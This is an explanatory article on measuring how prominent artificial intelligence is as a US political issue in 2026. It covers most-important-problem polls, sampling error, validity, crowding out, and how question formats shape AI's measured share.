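# Measuring How Prominent AI Is in Politics: Polls, Money, Advertisements, Legislation and Search Data

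## What issue salience is and how a measure of it is validated

Issue salience is the weight and attention a group gives a political issue, whatever its opinions on that issue. Political scientists first used the idea to explain votes. Two people may hold the same views on abortion and taxes but back different candidates because one votes based on abortion and the other based on taxes. Pollsters and journalists now use the word more broadly, for how prominent an issue is in public life at a given moment. People use this broader sense when they ask whether artificial intelligence has become a political issue in the United States, and they answer with measures such as poll percentages, the number of bills, and campaign spending on advertisements.

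Scholars do not agree on what "issue salience" means. Dennison (2019), in *A review of public issue salience*, found that research on elections left the concept underspecified and at times contradictory. Hanretty, Lauderdale and Vivyan (2019), in *A Choice-Based Measure of Issue Importance in the Electorate*, call an issue salient when voters can see a difference between the parties on it. By this definition the death penalty is not salient in Britain, because the parties do not contest it, although their survey found that British voters care about it a good deal. Alvarez and Morrier (2025), in *Do Polarized Issues Carry More Weight in Voter Decision-Making?*, use the term for the attention that political actors give to an issue. Other authors treat salience and personal importance as the same thing. To interpret a claim that "AI is salient", a reader therefore needs to know whether the author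 means attention or weight in a decision and, if attention, whose.

### Salience, opinion, concern and personal importance

A person can want the government to regulate AI and hardly ever think about the subject. A poll that finds a large majority for regulation measures the direction of opinion, and the same majority could exist for an issue that changes no votes. *Preferences, Problems and Representation* (Jennings and Wlezien, 2015) compared Americans' and Britons' preferences on public spending with the problems that people in each country named as most important, and found that the two series captured very different things. Alexander Kustov and James Dennison, writing on the political science site Good Authority (2024), illustrate how this difference affects policy with gun control in the United States, where most people favour stricter laws but a small group of opponents cares far more,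 votes on the issue and often wins.

Salience is also separate from concern, in the sense of worry. Respondents may rate a danger as serious when an interviewer raises it but not name it as the country's biggest problem. *The role of public issue salience in the relationship between political orientation* compares the two for climate change, using six rounds of the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, between 2008 and 2021. It measures salience as the share of people in a country who named climate change as the most important problem, and concern as how serious each person judged climate change to be. Where salience was higher, people on the left and right disagreed more about how serious the problem was. The data are observational and do not establish which came first, but they show that an issue can gain attention without everyone becoming more worried about it, which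 could also happen with AI.

Personal importance is how much an issue matters to one individual. Hanretty and colleagues define an issue as important to a voter to the extent that disagreeing with a candidate about it lowers the voter's support for that candidate. People's own reports of importance often fail to match this. In *Measuring issue salience in British elections*, Johns (2010) used survey data from the 2005 British election and found that many respondents named as "most important" an issue that was prominent in the campaign, although they knew little about it and it had little influence on their vote. They seem to have been reporting what the country was talking about. This is a defect in a measure used to model votes, but much less of one in a measure of whether AI has reached the national agenda.

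Salience is also relative in a way that importance need not be, since a respondent can call ten issues "very important" at once. *Measuring issue salience for political parties using LLMs*, in which Benoit and Laver use large language models to score party manifestos, compares salience to a fixed budget of time and effort that a politician divides among issues, with shares that add up to one. Suppose three issues have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and AI joins the list with a share of 0.1. The other three must then shrink to a total of 0.9, even if nobody cares less about any of them and their ranking stays the same. A percentage or score for AI therefore depends on which other issues the researcher included, and two different lists can give different figures for the same public in the same week.

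### "Important" and "problem" are different things

The oldest measure of public salience in the United States is the most-important-problem question, in which Gallup or another polling firm asks people to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. Wlezien's *On the Salience of Political Issues* (a 2003 working paper, published in final form in *Electoral Studies* in 2005) argues that the question mixes how important an issue is with how much of a problem it is. Researchers had long treated the answers as a direct measure of how much each issue mattered.

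His reasoning starts from a standard model of voting in which voters prefer the politician whose positions lie closest to their own. Each voter gives each issue a weight, and the weights add up to one. The weight is the issue's importance, *I*. An issue is a problem, *P*, to the extent that a gap exists between what the voter wants and what the voter gets, either from policy or from events. National defence can matter enormously to someone who is content with it, in which case it is important and not a problem. A badly run municipal car park may be a real problem of almost no importance. What makes an important problem is the product, *I* × *P*, and a voter's most important problem is the issue with the largest product:

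most important problem = the issue with the highest *I* × *P*

Some of the values in Wlezien's illustrative table show how this works. For one voter, the economy has an importance of 0.5 and a problem score of 0.5, which gives a product of 0.25. AI has an importance of only 0.1, but she thinks it is going very badly, so its problem score is 0.9 and its product is 0.09. She names the economy. If the economy recovers and its problem score falls to 0.1, its product drops to 0.05, and she names AI unless another issue scores higher. A pollster would then record one more mention of AI, although neither its importance to her nor her view of how it is going has changed.

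Wlezien tested how much this matters using Gallup's answers from the years after the Second World War. For 1973 to 2000 he took two rough measures of how bad things were: an index of leading economic indicators, and, as a stand-in for threats to national security, the share of Americans who disliked Russia minus the share who liked it. These two series alone accounted for about 73 percent of the variation over time in economic answers, just under 60 percent for foreign affairs, and about 68 percent for everything else. Changes in importance can explain at most the remainder, which also includes sampling error. The evidence is limited to 28 annual observations, and because the survey behind the Russia measure stopped asking the question in 1994, Wlezien carried the last value forward. Still, better measures of how bad things were would probably leave even less of the variation for importance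 to explain.

A survey question that asks people to name a problem also misses attention that comes without dissatisfaction. This matters for AI, which many people may enjoy using. If AI brought results that pleased voters, they might reward politicians for it and still never name it as a problem.

How serious the objection is depends on what the analyst means by salience. If salience means how much an issue affects people's votes, answers to the question are a poor measure of it. If it means attention, mixing importance with problem status does less harm, because a worsening problem is a common way for an issue to gain attention. Under either definition, competition between issues remains a problem. AI's share can fall because of a war or rise because inflation has eased, and a forecaster who looks only at AI's share will misjudge both changes.

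### Whose salience an indicator records

The salience of an issue depends on the person or group in question. *Political Ideology and Issue Importance* refers to a common distinction between contextual salience, when important actors in the political system give an issue a lot of attention, and individual salience, when it matters a great deal to some people and little to others. In American politics the relevant actors include voters, organised interests such as companies and trade associations, candidates, lawmakers and the press, and they may not care about AI at the same time or to the same degree. For example, a company may hire lobbyists over a rule that few voters have heard of. The table pairs each common indicator with the group whose behaviour produces it.

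| Indicator | Group it observes | What the analyst counts |
|---|---|---|
| Most-important-problem question | The adult public | Share of people who name AI without a prompt |
| Closed lists, importance ratings, paired comparisons | The adult public or registered voters | Choices or ratings among issues that the pollster supplies |
| Votes and choice experiments | Voters, or survey respondents choosing between invented candidates | How much a candidate's position on AI changes support |
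| Search data | People who use a search engine | Searches for AI terms relative to all searches |
| News coverage | Reporters and editors | Stories that mention AI |
| Lobbying reports | Companies, trade associations and other organised interests | Filings that name AI, and the organisations behind them |
| Campaign finance records | Donors and the groups they fund | Money that AI-focused groups raise and spend |
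| Campaign advertisements | Candidates, parties and outside groups | Advertisements that mention AI, or the money behind them |
| Bills, hearings, speeches and laws | Lawmakers | Documents that contain chosen words, often a simple keyword count |

Mistakes often come from treating a number in one row as evidence about a group in another. For example, a jump in bills is direct evidence about lawmakers, but it is evidence about voters only if lawmakers were responding to them, which has to be shown separately.

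### Reliability and sampling error

A measure is reliable if repeating it under the same conditions gives nearly the same result. If two pollsters put the same question to the same public in the same week, and one finds that 2 percent name AI while the other finds 3 percent, chance may be the whole explanation. For a random sample, the size of this chance variation is calculable. ABC News' *Sampling Error* (2008), a guide from the network's polling unit, gives the standard formula for the margin of error at 95 percent confidence:

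margin of error = 1.96 × √( *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n* )

Here *p* is the percentage written as a fraction, so 2 percent is 0.02, and *n* is the number of people in the sample. With 1,000 respondents and an even split, the margin is about 3.1 percentage points, the figure news reports usually print. The margin shrinks as the percentage moves away from 50. At 2 percent it is about 0.9 points, so the printed margin greatly overstates the uncertainty about a rarely named issue. In a subgroup of 200 people, though, the margin at 2 percent is 1.9 points, so the range extends almost to zero, and the formula is only a crude approximation for so few people.

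A change between two polls includes the sampling error of both. The margin for the change is 1.96 × √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ ). For a rise from 2 to 3 percent between two polls of 1,000 people, the margin is about 1.4 points, which is more than the rise itself. Mentions of AI would have grown by half, but only because ten more respondents named it. Pooling five such polls on each side of the comparison reduces the margin to about 0.6 points, which is small enough to distinguish the same rise from noise.

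Polls have a somewhat larger margin of error than the formula gives, because pollsters weight their samples to match the population. They measure this loss of precision as a design effect and multiply the margin by its square root. ABC News found an average design effect of 1.42 in six of its polls, which widens the margin by about a fifth. The formula also requires that everyone in the population had a known chance of selection. According to the American Association for Public Opinion Research's guide *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), it does not apply to online panels that people join by choice. Pollsters who use such panels often publish a "credibility interval" instead, which looks the same in print but depends on assumptions that may be hard to check. Neither figure includes errors caused by question wording or by differences between people who answer and people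 who refuse.

### Three tests of validity

A reliable measure can still measure the wrong thing. Validity is the extent to which a measure reflects the concept it is meant to measure. Researchers test the validity of salience measures indirectly because there is no true value of salience to compare them with.

Convergent validity is agreement between a measure and other measures of the same thing. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, compared British answers to two wordings, one asking for the most important "problem" and the other for the most important "issue". The answers were strikingly similar, but this is limited evidence that either wording measures salience, because both sets of answers mostly followed how bad things were in each area. Measures that share a flaw will also agree with each other, which is why agreement between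 two polls is weaker evidence than agreement between a poll and, say, a record of what people did.

A measure has discriminant validity if it does not respond to things it is not meant to measure, just as a thermometer should not respond to humidity. Wlezien's figures clearly fail this test. When the American economy worsened, fewer people named foreign problems, although the measure of foreign threat in his model had not changed. The share who named them was therefore a flawed measure of how much foreign affairs mattered, because it responded to the economy.

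A measure has predictive validity if it predicts the outcomes it should. If people vote on the issues they call important, then weighting each issue by its stated importance should improve a model of their votes. *New Measures of Issue Salience* (Niemi and Bartels, 1985) tested this with questions that the National Election Study, a long-running academic survey of American voters, introduced in 1979 and 1980. Across different question formats, samples and coding schemes, the importance questions added little or nothing to the explanation of votes. One explanation, which Hanretty and colleagues favour, is that people have poor access to the reasons for their own choices and so cannot report the weights they use. The 1985 result concerns individual voters, and a question that cannot identify which voters will act on AI may still give early warning that candidates will start talking about it.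 Only a separate test against candidates' behaviour could show whether it does.

### A short chronology

Present-day AI has a short political history in the United States. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought the technology to a mass audience, on November 30, 2022. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision meant to keep states from enforcing their own AI laws for up to ten years. In August 2025 technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, the first large super PAC devoted to AI, and Meta announced super PACs of its own that August and September. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns but may not coordinate with candidates. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026)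 reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Americans elected the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate in the midterm elections on November 3, 2026.

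## Open-ended questions about the most important problem

Gallup first asked Americans to name the country's most important problem in 1939 and has asked every month since 2001. The question is useful for tracking AI because interviewers offer no list, so anyone who answers "artificial intelligence" has thought of it without help. In 2026 so few people gave that answer that rounding and chance could account for most of the movement in the figure.

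### How Gallup produces its monthly figure

Gallup asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" For its July 2026 poll, Gallup (2026) interviewed a random sample of 1,200 adults by cell phone and landline from July 1 to 19. It weighted the sample to match the adult population on traits such as age, education, region and party identification. Interviewers ask this question before those about the economy, so the economic questions cannot prompt the answer.

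Respondents may name more than one problem, and Gallup sorts their answers by hand into nearly fifty categories. Some are policy areas, such as healthcare, while others are closer to complaints about national life, such as "Lack of respect for each other". Each percentage is the share of respondents who gave an answer in that category, so the percentages add up to more than 100. In October 2026 the total was 137 percent, or nearly 1.4 answers per person.

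Gallup's subtotals, however, count each person once. In July, after weighting, 336 people gave 374 economic answers, so the subtotal for economic problems was 28 percent rather than 31. Adding up the individual lines therefore overstates the share of people who named an economic problem. The column total also varies from month to month, and ranged from 133 to 143 percent between November 2025 and July 2026. A small category can gain a few mentions simply because people named more problems that month.

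The running table in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* has no separate category for AI. The nearest is "Advancement of computers/technology", which is broad enough to include complaints about smartphones or social media. That category stood at 1 percent in December 2025 and April 2026, and below 0.5 percent in every other month from November 2025 to July 2026. It was at 1 percent in August, September and October 2026.

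### What a printed 1 percent can show

Gallup rounds to whole numbers and prints an asterisk for anything above zero but under 0.5 percent. In a sample of 1,000 people, an asterisk means one to four respondents and "1%" means five to fourteen. One more respondent can move a problem from an asterisk to 1 percent, but the published figure stays the same if the number of respondents who name it nearly triples from five to fourteen.

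Chance alone would produce such flips. Suppose that exactly 0.5 percent of adults would name technology every month, and that Gallup draws a fresh random sample of 1,000 each time. About 44 percent of the samples would include four or fewer people who named it and would show an asterisk. Nearly all the others would show 1 percent. Two successive months would differ about half the time, even though nobody had changed their mind. A forecasting question about whether this line would reach 1 percent in a given month would therefore be close to a coin toss.

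The three successive months at 1 percent from August to October are somewhat better evidence of a rise than any one of them. The category reached 1 percent in five of the twelve months from November 2025 to October 2026. If those five months had been spread at random, the chance that they would include all of the last three is about 1 in 22. That is suggestive, but a pattern noticed only after looking at the data deserves less weight than the calculation implies.

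Gallup's toplines, which give the full results of each poll, include weighted counts of respondents. The technology category had about three of 1,200 respondents in July and about three of the 1,001 adults interviewed in May (Gallup, 2026). So the share was probably near 0.3 percent in late spring and early summer, and from August it was somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5 percent. The increase could be as small as two people per thousand or as large as twelve.

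Weighting makes the figures noisier than these calculations assume. Gallup's margin of error for the July poll, which includes the design effect, is 4 points, compared with 2.8 for a simple random sample of 1,200. The July sample was therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of 600.

A published figure of 1 percent shows that AI was nowhere near the top of the list. Even in the least favourable case, with an unrounded figure of 1.4 percent and a sample only as precise as 500 random respondents, the true share would very probably be below 3 percent, while 28 percent of adults named the government or poor leadership in July. The figure is much less useful for detecting growth, because with a sample that imprecise, the category would have to rise from 1 percent to about 3 percent before the change was clearly larger than chance would produce.

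### Where answers about AI can go

Some people who worry about AI may instead name one of its effects, most obviously job losses. In a February poll, YouGov (2026) found that most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs available. Someone who answers "people losing their jobs to computers" could be counted under "Unemployment/Jobs", technology, or both, since Gallup records several answers per person. A complaint about data centers driving up electricity bills might be counted under energy or the cost of living, and anger at technology companies might be counted under corporate corruption. Gallup does not explain in the toplines how coders choose among these categories.

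The counts limit how many answers about AI the narrow categories could contain. In July, about ten people were counted under unemployment and jobs, five under corporate corruption, three under technology and none under energy. Even if all these answers were about AI, they would have come from at most 18 people, or 1.5 percent of the sample. The limit was higher in June, when unemployment stood at 3 percent and energy at 1 percent, but the four categories together could not have exceeded 6 percent. Most people who named jobs were presumably thinking of something other than AI, so the true number is probably far below these limits.

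The large categories are harder to bound. Gallup's "Other non-economic" category held 4 percent of respondents in July and 9 percent in February, many times more than technology in either month. The government category is larger still, and people put very different things into it. Gallup's *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem* reports that most Democrats who named government in February 2026 pointed to President Trump or his administration, while Republicans more often criticised Democrats, corruption or gridlock. The immigration category combined Republicans who wanted more enforcement with Democrats who objected to it. If mentions of technology grew, the total could similarly combine people who want AI slowed down with people who fear that China will build it first.

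The magazine Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) offers a rare look at what voters mean by a vague label. Voters chose the biggest issues from a closed list, and the pollster then asked the 294 people who had picked "political corruption" what kind they meant. Of these, 39 percent described corruption within the Trump administration, and only 9 percent mentioned the influence of wealthy elites and corporate interests. Few "corruption" answers in that poll were about companies of any sort, so very few can have been about AI companies.

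The Policy Agendas Project has recoded the Gallup series to make it consistent over time. *Gallup's Most Important Problem Data Codebook* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2015) describes how the project sorts the answers into the same policy topics it uses for other records of political attention, which makes it easier to compare public concern with, for example, congressional activity. Recoding cannot separate out AI when researchers start from Gallup categories that already combine it with something else.

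For the same reason, the published series can't be used to identify the month when a respondent first named AI. The table shows when the technology category rose above the rounding threshold, and it would look the same if the answers had been about phones. Identifying that month would require the verbatim answers.

### How much the wording matters

Gallup's question limits people to problems facing the country today. In *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, Yeager and colleagues (2011) asked some respondents this traditional question and others what would be the most serious problem facing the world in the future if nothing were done to stop it. Few respondents named global warming or the environment in answer to the first question, but far more did in answer to the second.

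As with climate change, much of the worry about AI concerns what it may do in coming years. A question about the future would probably raise AI's share too, although the experiment concerned another issue and does not show by how much. Gallup's figure is still valid, since politicians respond to what voters want done now, and an issue that people place in the future may affect few votes at the next election. The two wordings measure different things, so an analyst needs to say which one is relevant.

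Smaller changes, such as replacing "problem" with "issue", seem to matter less, as the British comparison showed.

Adding a list of issues to the question makes a much larger difference. In July 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) divided its panel into two groups and asked both which one issue they would most like to hear candidates for Congress in their district talk about. The first group (1,793 people) answered in their own words, while the second (1,761 people) chose from five issues or wrote in another.

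| Issue | Own words | Five-issue list |
|---|---|---|
| The economy | 27% | 47% |
| Healthcare | 4% | 19% |
| Immigration | 7% | 14% |
| Foreign policy | 4% | 5% |
| Education | 1% | 5% |
| Technology or AI | 2% | Not offered |
| No answer | 27% | 2% |

The share of people who picked healthcare was almost five times as high when they saw it on the screen. Without a prompt, 2 percent had named technology and AI, but Pew reported no figure for the group shown a list, because AI was not on it and too few people wrote it in. Both groups came from the same panel in the same week, so the question format probably explains the differences. The open format also demands a lot of people, since more than a quarter gave no answer to it.

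### Other open questions asked in 2026

Pew's 2 percent is the clearest figure for AI in any of these open-ended questions, and it was several times Gallup's figure for the same month. The gap is too wide for sampling error to explain. Pew's category is called "Tech/AI", so coders had an obvious place to put answers about AI. Pew also asked what people want candidates to discuss, and a voter can want to hear about AI without thinking it is the country's most important problem.

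The two polls also differ in how many people give no answer. Gallup interviews people by telephone, and only 3 percent had no opinion in July. Pew's respondents mostly answered online, where leaving a box blank is easy. When Pew asked registered voters a nearly identical question by telephone in June 2018, only 5 percent gave no answer. Counting only people who answered Pew's 2026 question would raise AI's share from 2 percent to about 2.7 percent. Some pollsters publish their figures this way. AP-NORC's *2026* (2025) reports on a December 2025 poll that let people list up to five problems for the government to work on, and it calculates percentages among those who listed at least one. Both choices raise every issue's share, so its numbers should not go on the same chart as Gallup's.

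Publishers also decide which results are large enough to show. The chart in Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026) includes only answers that at least 4 percent of registered voters gave. It leaves out AI, which 2 percent named and which appears only in the full results. Small issues are often left out this way, so a journalist searching headlines for AI would find nothing until well after its share had begun to rise.

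The Napolitan News Service, Scott Rasmussen's polling outlet, codes answers with Sensemaker, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that runs on the Gemini language model. Its *In Their Own Words* (2026) reports on an online survey of 2,000 registered voters in late April. The economy led with 28 percent, followed by the war in Iran with 24 percent. The 24 percent combines three labels: Iran at 11 percent, foreign policy at 10 and war at 3. If the outlet had kept them separate, politics would have come second with 15 percent. The public summary gives no figure for AI. If AI became more prominent, the outlet would face the same choice about whether to combine "AI", "data centers" and "tech companies", and that choice could determine whether AI appeared among the leading issues.

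The Economist/YouGov (2026) also publishes coded answers to an open question about the most important issue, most recently from 1,381 registered voters surveyed on October 2–5. The open question is third in the published tables, and four questions about AI are numbers 28 to 31. If the questionnaire followed the same order, the AI questions could not have prompted anyone to mention AI in the open question. Asking them first would probably produce more mentions of AI, so analysts comparing polls should check the question order.

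Ipsos runs a comparable monthly telephone poll of about 1,000 adults in Britain. According to Ipsos' *Issues Index January 2026* (2026), interviewers ask first for the most important issue facing Britain and then for other important issues. Ipsos publishes the answers to the first question both separately and combined with the answers to the second, so readers can distinguish an issue that a few people consider most important from one that many people mention second or third. In Ipsos' *Issues Index April 2026* (2026), the published list of leading issues runs down to 8 percent and does not include AI. This is consistent with the American polls but rules out much less, since AI could have reached 7 percent and still not appeared.

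### Crowding out

Issues compete for a place in people's answers, and researchers call this competition crowding out. In the sharpest example in Gallup's series, the share of Americans naming an economic problem fell from 39 percent in the poll dated September 7, 2001, to 20 percent in the one dated October 11, after the September 11 attacks. The economy was in recession throughout, and fewer people named an economic problem because they had something else to name, not because they had become content with the economy.

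Crowding out should be weaker when people can give several answers, but it still appears strong in Gallup's 2026 figures. The United States and Israel began military strikes on Iran on February 28, after Gallup had finished its February interviews.

| Category (percent of adults, 2026) | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War in the Middle East | under 0.5 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
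| Wars in general, fear of war | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Immigration | 20 | 14 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| Cost of living, inflation | 8 | 10 | 11 | 15 | 14 | 11 |
| Computers and technology | under 0.5 | under 0.5 | 1 | under 0.5 | under 0.5 | under 0.5 |
| Total of all answers | 135 | 133 | 134 | 133 | 137 | 133 |

From February to April the two war categories gained about 12 points between them, and immigration lost 9. People could name more than one problem, but on average they gave about as many answers as before, so the war displaced other subjects. Immigration had doubled from 10 to 20 percent between January and February, which Gallup attributes in part to the killing of two US citizens by immigration agents, and some of that increase would probably have faded even without the war.

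Britain saw a similar shift. The share naming defence, foreign affairs or terrorism rose from 15 percent in Ipsos' *Issues Index February 2026* (2026) to 31 percent in Ipsos' *Issues Index March 2026* (2026), while immigration fell from 41 to 37 percent, then to 32 percent in April. By July, defence had fallen back to 18 percent and immigration had risen to 43 percent, according to Ipsos' *Issues Index July 2026* (2026). Immigration's recovery as the war receded is consistent with crowding out, but the figures cannot prove that one change caused the other.

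In the United States, emerging issues also compete with a more permanent answer, the government itself. Mentions of government and poor leadership averaged 10 percent from 2000 to 2016 and 27 percent in the first year of Trump's second term, according to Gallup. When Gallup asked people in 107 countries about their country's biggest problem in 2025, only eight countries besides the United States ranked politics first, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026). More than a quarter of American adults name the government, often with no second answer, which leaves less room for an issue such as AI.

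AI's share is currently too small for crowding out to show. If a new war took 12 of the 135 points and every other category shrank in proportion, an issue at 1 percent would fall to about 0.9 percent, and the table would still show 1 percent. If AI ever reached 10 percent, the same war would lower its share by about a point, and one on the scale of 2001 could halve it. An analyst would then need to compare AI with other issues unrelated to the war, or wait until the war had passed.

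A small issue can also gain when a big one recedes, but that probably doesn't explain the technology category's move to 1 percent in August, because the share of Americans naming any economic problem rose that month from 28 to 38 percent. Importance ratings, such as those *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports for October, largely avoid this competition between issues because people can call every issue important.

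## Issue lists, importance ratings and paired comparisons

Two surveys from the same week of October 2026 differed widely on how much Americans cared about AI. On October 10–12, The Economist/YouGov asked 1,403 registered voters to name the country's most important problem in their own words. The published results had no category for AI, and only 2 percent of voters gave answers classed as "Other". On October 8–12, AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults which issues mattered to their vote in the midterms. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 35 percent put AI among the most important.

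The YouGov respondents had to think of AI themselves and choose it over their other concerns, while the AP-NORC respondents only had to agree that AI mattered after the pollster had brought it up. Pollsters can supply the issues in several formats, and the choice of format largely determines the result. Respondents choose from a fixed set of issues in a closed list, rate one issue at a time in an importance rating, and pick which of two issues matters more in a paired comparison.

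### What each format found for AI in 2026

The lowest figure in the table comes from Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), a poll of districts that both parties hoped to win. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a national poll run by the magazine The Argument. The Gallup and Quinnipiac University figures come from EconoTimes. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports a second AP-NORC question, and *Nine things on US voters' minds ahead of midterm elections* (Lange, 2026) covers the last Reuters/Ipsos poll before the vote. The monthly list question comes from Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026).

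| Pollster | Dates and sample | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research | May 5–14; 1,500 likely voters in battleground districts | The one issue Congress should make a top priority, from a list of 23 | AI: 1% |
| Puck | July; voters nationally | The biggest issue facing the country, from a list of 16 | AI: 2% |
| The Argument | May 29–June 3; 3,008 registered voters | Their top two issues | AI: 6% |
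| Gallup | October 1–19; registered voters | How important each issue is to their vote for Congress | Data center construction "extremely important": 30% |
| AP-NORC | October 8–12; 1,119 adults | Which issues are among the most important for their vote | AI: 35% |
| AP-NORC | Same poll; registered voters | What the next Congress should treat as a high priority | New laws regulating AI: about 40% |
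| Reuters/Ipsos | October 29–November 2; 1,765 adults (result for registered voters) | How important it is to limit data center construction | "Very important" or "the most important issue": 42% |
| Quinnipiac | September 24–27; 1,202 adults | Whether AI guardrails are important | Important: 91% |

AP-NORC's 35 percent probably describes registered voters too. The same results put the economy at 85 percent, while EconoTimes' *Poll Finds Economy and Cost of Living Tie as Top Midterm Issues* (2026) gives 83 percent for all adults and notes that 925 of the 1,119 respondents were registered to vote.

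Some of the gap between 1 and 35 percent could be a real increase between May and October, but the YouGov result from October makes it unlikely that an increase explains most of it. Other issues show the same pattern. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey in which 62 percent of registered voters called education very important to their vote. When Puck made voters pick a single issue, 1 percent picked education. A surge in concern about schools between July and October is not a plausible explanation for that difference.

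The question format affects the ranking of issues as well as their percentages. In Pew's ratings, education ranked slightly above immigration, at 62 percent to 59, but on Puck's list immigration led education by 10 percent to 1. The top issue is more stable. Napolitan News Service (2026) consistently finds economic issues in the lead in both its list and open-ended polls. For an issue ranked in the middle or lower, as AI is, a change of format can easily be mistaken for a change in the public's priorities.

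### Closed lists

Puck asks voters to pick the issue they consider the biggest for the country from a closed list of sixteen, shown in random order so that no issue benefits from being listed first. A follow-up asks for the second biggest issue and leaves out the one already chosen. In Puck's *April 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1 percent of voters chose AI first and 3 percent chose it first or second. In July the figures were 2 and 4 percent.

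Those are small numbers, but few issues on the list do much better. In July AI's combined 4 percent equalled the figure for taxes and exceeded those for education, abortion and gun rights, which had 2 percent each. Cost of living took 45 percent and political corruption 30, and the other issues shared what was left. Few campaign strategists would dismiss abortion because of its 2 percent, so AI's 4 percent is a poor reason to dismiss AI. Forced choice separates the leading issues from the rest very well but gives little information about the order among the rest.

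An issue's share also depends on which other issues are on the list. In February 2026, 23 percent of Navigator Research's respondents chose "threats to democracy" as the top priority for Congress. In May the pollster added seven options, including "integrity of elections" and "reining in government overreach". Threats to democracy fell to 12 percent, while these two new options took 5 and 6 percent, so the three together again came to 23 percent. Navigator also changed its set of congressional districts in May, so this was not a clean experiment, but the simplest reading is that the new list split people with the same concern among three options.

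AI could lose votes to jobs, the cost of living or corruption in the same way. A pollster who offered "AI" alongside "data centers" and "jobs lost to automation" would probably record a lower figure for AI but a higher total for the three. Navigator added AI and six other issues to its list in May, so it has no earlier figure to compare with AI's 1 percent. An analyst who entered zeros for the earlier polls would show a rise that came only from the change in the questionnaire.

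In polls that let people choose two issues, 2 percent chose AI in Navigator's, 4 percent in Puck's and 6 percent in The Argument's. The gap between 2 and 6 percent is several times larger than sampling error could produce with samples of 1,500 and 3,008. The likely causes are differences in the other issues offered, differences between battleground voters and voters nationally, and Navigator's mention of Congress, since a voter may worry about AI without expecting Congress to deal with it.

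The Argument's poll also shows that many people can fear AI even when few list it as a top issue. Among its respondents, 27 percent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, and 25 percent thought so without putting AI in their top two issues. Only about 2 percent both thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two, so most of the 6 percent who ranked it there must have had other reasons, perhaps their jobs or their children. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until voters see an effect in their own lives, and compares it with abortion, where polls gave little warning of how badly Republicans would suffer after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. If that is right, steady readings of 1 and 2 percent are a poor guide to what would follow a crisis.

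Political professionals seem to have had a view of voters' priorities similar to the results of the forced-choice polls. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey of senior congressional staff, asked which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Inflation and the cost of living appeared in 93 percent of answers and "artificial intelligence/data centers" in 6 percent, with almost no difference between the parties. The survey measures what staffers believed about voters, which may affect what their bosses choose to talk about more than voters' actual priorities do.

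### Why importance ratings run high

Ratings run high because people can call every issue important, and because calling a serious-sounding subject unimportant may feel careless. EconoTimes lists five issues from the AP-NORC poll: the economy at 85 percent, the cost of living at 84, healthcare at 69, the war with Iran at 64 and AI at 35. These add up to 337 percent, so the average voter rated more than three of the five "among the most important". The six issues that Kiley and colleagues report from Pew's results add up to 403 percent, so the average voter rated about four of the six very important.

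The Reuters/Ipsos poll shows the contrast within a single sample. When voters had to name the top issue for deciding their vote, 48 percent said the cost of living, 26 percent democratic norms and 13 percent immigration, which left 13 percent for all other answers. Yet 42 percent of the same voters rated limiting data center construction as very important or the most important issue, so many of them must have named a different issue as their top one.

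The wording of the response labels also affects the figures. Gallup's published figure counts only people who call an issue "extremely important", while Pew's counts those who call it "very important". *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026), an article on the news site Alhurra, states that 50 percent of registered voters called the economy extremely important, apparently using Gallup's October poll. A few paragraphs later it says that 84 percent did, citing Pew, but that is Pew's "very important" figure. A careless reader could mistake the 34-point gap between the two labels for a rise in the economy's importance.

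An importance rating can depend on which side people take, and this is easy to miss. Gallup asked about data center construction, so people who wanted more of it could also call it extremely important. Reuters/Ipsos asked about *limiting* construction, so its 42 percent figure reflects both how much people care and which side they take. On transgender issues, the same poll had an item for each side. Keeping transgender girls and women out of women's sports was rated very important or the most important issue by 38 percent, and protecting transgender people's rights by 25 percent. Either figure alone would understate how many people cared about the subject.

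Quinnipiac's 91 percent measures opinion, not salience. It is already so high that it has almost no room to rise if AI becomes a bigger political issue. The same poll found that 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. That question included a trade-off between safety and speed within AI, but it didn't make respondents weigh AI against other issues, such as grocery prices. The 72 percent opposition to a local data center is also an opinion. Pew's finding that 61 percent of voters dislike elected officials who support building data centers in their area is an opinion too, though it is closer to a voting decision.

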